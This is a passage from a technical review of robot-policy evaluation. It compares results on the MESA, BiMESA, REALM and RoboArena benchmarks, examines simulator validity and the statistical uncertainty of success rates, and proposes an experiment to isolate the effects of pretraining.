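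This is good evidence that REALM's results reflect how policies perform on a physical robot, but Sedlacek and colleagues checked this only for visual and behavioral factors. They made no such comparison for the five purely semantic factors, such as instructions that require general knowledge. These factors bear most directly on what a policy keeps from its VLM.

In the full test, with about 4,000 simulated attempts per model, the factors that changed the scores most were:

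1. an unseen object to handle;
2. a new position for the object;
3. added distracting objects;
4. an instruction that requires knowledge of the world;
5. an instruction that describes a need or a use.

Changing the skill while keeping the object the same did less harm than changing the object. Blur and lighting had the smallest effects.

The ranking is less reliable towards the bottom. Each factor's value is the root mean square of the changes in average score across all combinations of model and task, and each average came from only 25 attempts. If single attempts vary with a standard deviation of 0.35, which is plausible for a score between 0 and 1, chance alone would produce a value of about 0.10. The purely visual factors all had values of at least 0.12, so the weakest of them may have had little effect. The drop of 0.12 in the two π models' average scores when the object moved is more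 reliable because it covers ten tasks.

Jain and colleagues built their simulated scenes from short videos of real ones. Before testing, they briefly fine-tuned each policy on a mixture that included about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes. The simulated scores were too unreliable to rank the policies without this step, but their correlation with real performance averaged 0.83 after it. The method ranks policies well but doesn't predict their actual success rates. One policy, trained on DROID data directly from the VLM PaliGemma, did particularly badly in simulation compared with its real performance. Jain and colleagues suspect the cause was its lack of broad robot pretraining. If so, simulated tests may be biased against the policies researchers need to isolate the effect of web pretraining.

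SimplerEnv was used for the INT-ACT results and some of VLM4VLA's. Li and colleagues validated it on 2024 policies, using more than 1,500 pairs of simulated and real attempts. According to Jain and colleagues, its results no longer track real performance well for recent generalist policies, and it can't test policies that use a wrist camera. Wilcox and colleagues show that an unadapted simulator can be badly misleading. They ran three π models trained on real DROID data in their benchmark without further training, and each completed less than 2% of the intermediate steps.

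### One change at a time

Wilcox and colleagues avoid that problem by training every policy on the same simulated demonstrations. MESA has 7,000 demonstrations of 70 tasks for a single arm, and its two-armed version, BiMESA, has 6,833 demonstrations of 57 tasks. Software generated most of these demonstrations by adapting a smaller number of human ones to new scenes. Every scene also contains objects for other tasks the robot could do, so a policy can't infer the instruction from the image alone. When the team gave π0.5 random instructions, it succeeded only when it guessed the right task, whereas OpenVLA-OFT had succeeded on most of LIBERO with no instruction.

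Each version has five suites:

- **Familiar:** the training tasks, with a new set of surrounding objects.
- **Spatial:** the target lies on the other half of the table, or the task falls to the other arm.
- **Instance:** the object is a new example of a familiar kind.
- **Composite:** familiar steps appear in a new combination.
- **Category:** the kind of object is absent from the benchmark's training data.

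The success rates with two arms, in percent, were:

| Suite | Diffusion policy, from scratch | PaliGemma, no earlier robot data | π0 | GR00T N1.6 | π0.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol, no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 13.0 | 43.8 | 45.9 | 47.0 | 68.7 | 41.2 |
| Spatial | 18.8 | 50.8 | 49.2 | 46.2 | 70.5 | 41.8 |
| Instance | 9.4 | 28.6 | 23.9 | 36.7 | 48.1 | 43.9 |
| Composite | 5.7 | 17.9 | 18.4 | 22.1 | 37.5 | 34.7 |
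| Category | 5.8 | 10.9 | 10.6 | 26.1 | 18.6 | 52.4 |

(The suites contain different tasks, so a higher score on the spatial suite doesn't mean that moving objects helped. On matched tasks, policies generally did worse after the change.)

The second and third columns give the cleanest comparison, because the two policies have the same architecture and VLM and differ mainly in that π0 first trained on a large robot dataset. With a single arm, this pretraining raised the average over the five suites from 22.8% to 31.7%. With two arms it made little difference (30.4% and 29.6%), although the dataset included similar two-armed robots. Broad robot experience did not reliably improve generalization here. Adding 7,360 demonstrations of 736 other tasks to the single-arm training set did not help either, except that π0 improved on the spatial suite. This was a narrow test of variety, because the added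 tasks used the same verbs with other objects and the training time stayed the same.

GR00T, whose VLM stayed frozen, was the best fine-tuned policy on unfamiliar kinds of object. This fits the erosion argument, but GR00T also uses a different VLM and different robot data from the other policies.

For failed attempts, the benchmark also records whether the robot completed some other feasible task instead. The team reports

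language-following rate = *S* / (*S* + *D*)

where *S* is the share of attempts that complete the requested task and *D* the share that complete a wrong one. Solving for *D* gives an approximate breakdown of π0.5's two-armed results:

| Suite | Right task | Wrong task | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 69% | 5% | 26% |
| Spatial | 71% | 9% | 21% |
| Instance | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| Composite | 38% | 9% | 53% |
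| Category | 19% | 46% | 35% |

On unfamiliar kinds of object, π0.5 completed the wrong task more than twice as often as the right one. It usually moved competently but chose the wrong thing, which is the opposite of the claim that understanding carries over and execution does not. In the single-arm version, it often chose an object that looked similar to the right one, such as an apple instead of a peach or a tomato. Most attempts at new combinations of steps were unfinished, and these are harder to interpret because the robot may have misunderstood the task, executed it badly, or both.

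GPT-6.1 Sol, a general model from OpenAI, controlled the grippers by setting their target positions. It was the only system that did no worse on unfamiliar objects than on familiar ones. It succeeded on 64.1% of the familiar pick-and-place tasks, but on 26.5% of the handoffs between arms and 13.1% of the tasks with drawers and other moving parts. It took a median of 13 times as long as the simulated robot needed to make the movements.

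The π models' private robot data may include some of the objects in MESA's category suite, so MESA does not establish which of those objects are new to the models. MESA's tasks are also simple, with no mobile robots, long chores or delicate handling.

### How certain a success rate is

Figure reported that Helix 2.5 succeeded in 237 of 420 trials in 30 homes. The success rate is *p* = 237/420 = 0.564. If the trials were independent, its standard error would be

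√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.564 × 0.436/420) ≈ 0.024

and the usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side, would be about 56% plus or minus 5 points.

Trials in one home are not independent. If a bedroom is cramped or its duvet is slippery, the robot is likely to fail there repeatedly, and the later failures add little new information about other homes. Statisticians describe this with the correlation ρ between the outcomes of two trials in the same home. With *m* trials per home, *n* trials are worth only

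*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If Figure spread its trials evenly, *m* is 14:

| ρ | Equivalent independent trials | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 420 | ± 5 points |
| 0.1 | 183 | ± 7 points |
| 0.2 | 117 | ± 9 points |
| 1 | 30 | ± 18 points |

Home-by-home results would show which row is closest to the truth. The last row assumes the extreme case, where every trial in a home has the same outcome. Even then, the gap between 56% with Index and 8% without it would be more than four standard errors, so the benefit of Index is clear. The uncertainty matters more for small improvements. Detecting a rise from 56% to 60% with 80% probability would take about 2,400 independent trials of each policy. Testing both policies in the same homes would reduce this number, because difficult rooms would affect both.

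BiMESA's category suite has only 17 tasks, and GR00T's success rate varied widely between them, from 60% for putting a scone on a plate to 4% for putting a sausage on a baking sheet. More attempts at these tasks would make the average more precise, but would show little about how GR00T would do with a different set of foods.

### Who runs the tests

Developers themselves ran most of the experiments on unfamiliar homes, tasks and robots. They chose the rooms, the tasks and the policies to compare against, and some are using the results to raise money. Figure's blind trials reduce one source of bias, but not the influence of those choices.

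In *Where Autonomy Works*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (February 2026) reviewed the evidence on 14 robot tasks. They found that developers rarely demonstrate transfer to new objects and places, and advised readers not to assume it unless a test explicitly shows it. The two exceptions among household tasks were folding laundry and tidying a bedroom. Physical Intelligence's π0.6 had folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, and π0.5 had tidied homes absent from its training data.

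The review also describes skills that had not been shown to transfer. Physical Intelligence's robot could turn a key in a lock, but the company had not shown it using other locks. Cleaning robots had not been tested with a nearly full dishwasher or dried-on food. A robot can also be reliable at a task without generalizing beyond it. A robot from the company DYNA folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial clients, and 99% met the quality standard, but the towels were uniform, so the result is little evidence of how well the robot would fold a family's laundry.

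The main additions since then are the results for π0.7 and Helix 2.5. The three chores in Figure's Helix 2.5 results fall within the two areas that Rivière and Denain had already singled out, so they make the evidence there much stronger but don't extend it to cooking or repairs. The π0.7 results go beyond those areas, but the clearest example, the air fryer, is also the one for which the training data included similar episodes. Both sets of results come from the developers.

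Outside testing exists on a smaller scale. On RoboArena, volunteers in different laboratories run pairs of anonymous policies on tasks of their choice and say which did better. RoboArena converts the results into Elo ratings like those used in chess. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* argues that such tournaments suit robotics, where trials are expensive, because they need fewer of them, and that crowdsourced tasks make it harder to tune a policy to the test. Tournaments can still be manipulated. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams volunteered as evaluators but often left their assigned comparisons unfinished.

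RoboArena and MESA both rank π0.5 first. RoboArena also rates the PaliGemma policy without earlier robot data above π0, by 1,527 points to 1,449, which implies that it would beat π0 in about 61% of comparisons. The single-arm version of MESA ranks π0 higher. The two benchmarks therefore give inconsistent results on how much broad robot pretraining adds, even with the VLM held fixed.

### An experiment that would separate the views

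Each existing experiment covers only part of the dispute over training data. RT-2 compared policies trained with and without web pretraining, Figure compared policies trained with and without human recordings, and DreamZero compared video with images and text. The experiments used different robots, data and tests, so their results can't be combined into a single ranking.

A decisive experiment would give every policy the same robot data, action expert and tests, and vary two things. One is the backbone's pretraining: none, web images and text, web video, or recordings of human behaviour. The other is whether the training method protects the backbone, for example by blocking the action expert's gradients and penalizing drift from a frozen copy. One of the eight resulting versions protects a backbone with random weights, which is a useful control because any benefit from protection there can't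 come from preserving knowledge.

The four kinds of pretraining should use networks of similar size and equal computing power, as far as their designs allow. The recordings of human behaviour should include tracked hand movements, since otherwise they would be another selection of video. The robot data should be public so that outsiders can check what is unseen. Each version needs several training runs. The tests should cover familiar conditions as well as each kind of shift, and record which object the robot approached and whether it finished the right task, a wrong one or neither. Policies saved partway through training could help estimate β.

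The five views predict different results:

| View | Result in its favour | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining carries over to action | Web images and text improve unseen movements, beyond what familiar scores predict | They improve only the choice of object |
| Understanding carries over, execution does not | Web pretraining makes the robot approach the right object more often, but not finish more often once it has | It improves both |
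| Robot training erodes pretraining | Protection helps pretrained backbones, mostly with objects and words missing from the robot data | It helps the random backbone just as much |
| Physical experience matters more | Human recordings beat web images and text under most shifts | Web images and text do as well or better |
| Video teaches movements better | Web video has its largest advantage on unseen movements | Its advantage is no larger there than on familiar tasks |

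More than one view could be right. For instance, human recordings might help most with new rooms, while web images might help most with unusual objects.

The main obstacle is the number of trials required. Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% success takes about 400 independent trials per policy, so testing eight versions under familiar conditions and four kinds of shift would take 16,000, even with only one training run each. Toyota's comparison of pretrained and single-task policies used 1,800 trials on physical robots. Simulation could supply most of the trials beyond that number, but it might rank the versions incorrectly. All eight would go straight from pretraining to the shared robot data, as did the PaliGemma policy that performed unexpectedly badly in the simulator built by Jain and colleagues. Each version would therefore need enough physical trials to check the simulator's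 ranking.
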